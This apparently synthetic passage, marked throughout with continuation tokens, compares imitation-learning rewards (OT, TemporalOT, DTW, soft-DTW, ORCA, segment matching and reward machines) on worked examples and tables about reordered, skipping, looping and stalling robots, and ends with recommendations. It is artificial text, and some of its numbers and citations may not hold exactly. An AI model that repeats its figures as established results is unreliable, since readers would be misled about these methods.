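Soft-DTW adds a smoothing parameter, and ORCA adds a temperature λ. Like the entropy weight ε in OT, both have to suit the scale of the distances. Good values can differ between environments. For example, Huey and colleagues set ε to 1 on Meta-World and 0 for the humanoid, and lowered their heuristic's threshold from 0.90 to 0.70.

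Rescaling the reward can also go wrong. Following Fu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues multiply all rewards in online training by a constant that makes the first episode's total 10 in absolute value. This works for penalties, which are usually large at first. If ORCA used the same rule and the first agent looped through 0, 1, 0, 1, its rewards would total only 0.12. The constant would then be about 83, which would raise the reward for each later step at the goal from 1 to about 83.

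### Sensitivity to the visual distance

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the small image encoder ResNet18 did worse than the larger ResNet50, sometimes because it missed key information in the image. The even larger ResNet152 was not clearly better than ResNet50.

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, scoring 14 image encoders by whether situations with similar encodings also involve similar robot movements. The score had a correlation of 0.77 with agents' average success on 21 simulated tasks when the agents were trained on distances between encoded images. There was no positive correlation when agents learned from the true task reward instead, though those results vary a lot between seeds. This fits the idea that the encoder affects success through the reward, although 14 encoders are a small sample.

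The same error in the distances can affect different rewards differently. Suppose the demonstrator's robot looks slightly different from the agent's, which adds 0.1 to every distance. The OT cost of every trajectory rises by exactly 0.1, so the ranking of trajectories stays the same. ORCA multiplies one score per demonstrated frame, so with 40 frames and λ = 1, the same error reduces every reward to exp(−4) of its original size, which is under 2 percent. The ranking again stays the same, but the learner gets a much weaker signal.

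### When another order is just as good

A demonstration shows one way to do a task, and a strict reward treats every detail of its order as essential. Suppose a robot has to water plants A and B and then go to its dock, D. The expert's path is S, A, B, D, where S is the start, but the robot could water the plants in either order. Let the distance between any two different places be 1. The table uses single-frame distances, no entropy term and λ = 1.

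| Robot | Path | OT cost | TemporalOT cost, k_m = 0 | TemporalOT cost, k_m = 1 | DTW cost | ORCA total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | S, A, B, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Other order | S, B, A, D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Skips plant B | S, A, D, D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 |

DTW, ORCA and the narrowest time window all reward the robot that leaves plant B dry more than the one that waters both plants in reverse order. OT ranks the three robots correctly because it ignores order. TemporalOT with k_m = 1 also ranks them correctly, but only because the swap is short. If each plant took 30 frames and k_m were 10, TemporalOT would penalize the swap too.

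One remedy is to record a demonstration for each acceptable order and use the best match. This is practical for two subtasks, but five interchangeable subtasks have 120 orders. A reward machine only has to record which subtasks are complete, so two plants need four states (neither, only A, only B, both) and five need only 32. Reward machines can also represent alternatives. In the example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent finds equipment, then mines either platinum or gold, and earns its reward on reaching the market.

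Faster routes differ because they are penalized for coverage as well as order. Suppose the demonstrator passed 1 and 2 on the way to 3 only to avoid an obstacle that is no longer there. An agent that jumps from 0 to 3 and waits has a cost of 2 under DTW and 0.75 even under plain OT. Under ORCA, it earns 0.135 per step at the goal instead of 1, so with γ = 0.9, the shortcut earns a higher return only if it saves at least 19 steps. Keeping only the essential frames in the demonstration solves this, but someone has to know which frames are essential.

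Ignoring order is the right choice when the order in the demonstration is accidental, as in collecting objects or wiping a table. It is also reasonable when the environment enforces the order or the task has no fixed sequence, as in balancing. With fixed datasets, the benefit of order can be too small to justify the extra assumptions. On six maze datasets and two robot-hand datasets, Dong and colleagues tuned a strong learner separately for OT and segment matching. The total scores were 482 with OT, 473 with segment matching and 657 with the true reward. These totals come from only three seeds, but they show no benefit from segment matching's time constraint.

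### Comparing the rewards

The table shows how much worse each agent scores than the faithful agent in the running example. A good reward produces large gaps in the first four columns and a small one in the last, because the agent in the last column pauses but still finishes the task.

| Reward | Reordering | Skipping | Looping | Stalling for good | Pausing, then finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
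| Nearest-state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OT | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Segment matching | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| TemporalOT, k_m = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| DTW | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Soft-DTW, average path cost | 1.42 | 0.56 | 3.40 | 2.93 | 0.48 |
| ORCA, over six steps | 2.13 | 1.90 | 3.23 | 3.17 | 1.90 |
| Ideal progress estimate | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable. The two stalling agents take six steps, so for segment matching and TemporalOT the demonstration stays at 3 for the last two steps. For ORCA, agents that reach 3 early stay there, and the looping agent keeps looping. The TemporalOT numbers leave out its context cost, which would penalize the reordering.

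DTW has the best results in the table, but the table leaves out discounting. Discounting would weaken DTW's penalty for stalling, which comes late, much more than ORCA's, which is immediate. ORCA's penalty for pausing is large here because the two lost steps are a third of the episode.

The choice depends on the task and on how the agent learns:

- **A fixed dataset and one good demonstration:** start with the nearest-state reward, which is cheap and has the fewest settings. With several demonstrations, try segment matching.
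- **Practice at about the demonstrator's speed:** segment matching is the simplest option. TemporalOT is worth trying if the timing varies by a few steps. Both also suit tasks where duration matters, such as holding parts together while glue sets.
- **A video with pauses or sped-up parts:** use ORCA. Pretrain with TemporalOT if TemporalOT makes some progress by itself.
- **Scoring complete attempts:** DTW with fixed endpoints works well if the score is not discounted.
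- **A model that outputs whole sequences of actions:** use soft-DTW, because training can use its gradient.
- **A few essential events that a program can detect:** track them with a reward machine and give its state to the agent.
- **Subtasks that can come in any order:** use OT, or a reward machine that records which ones are complete.
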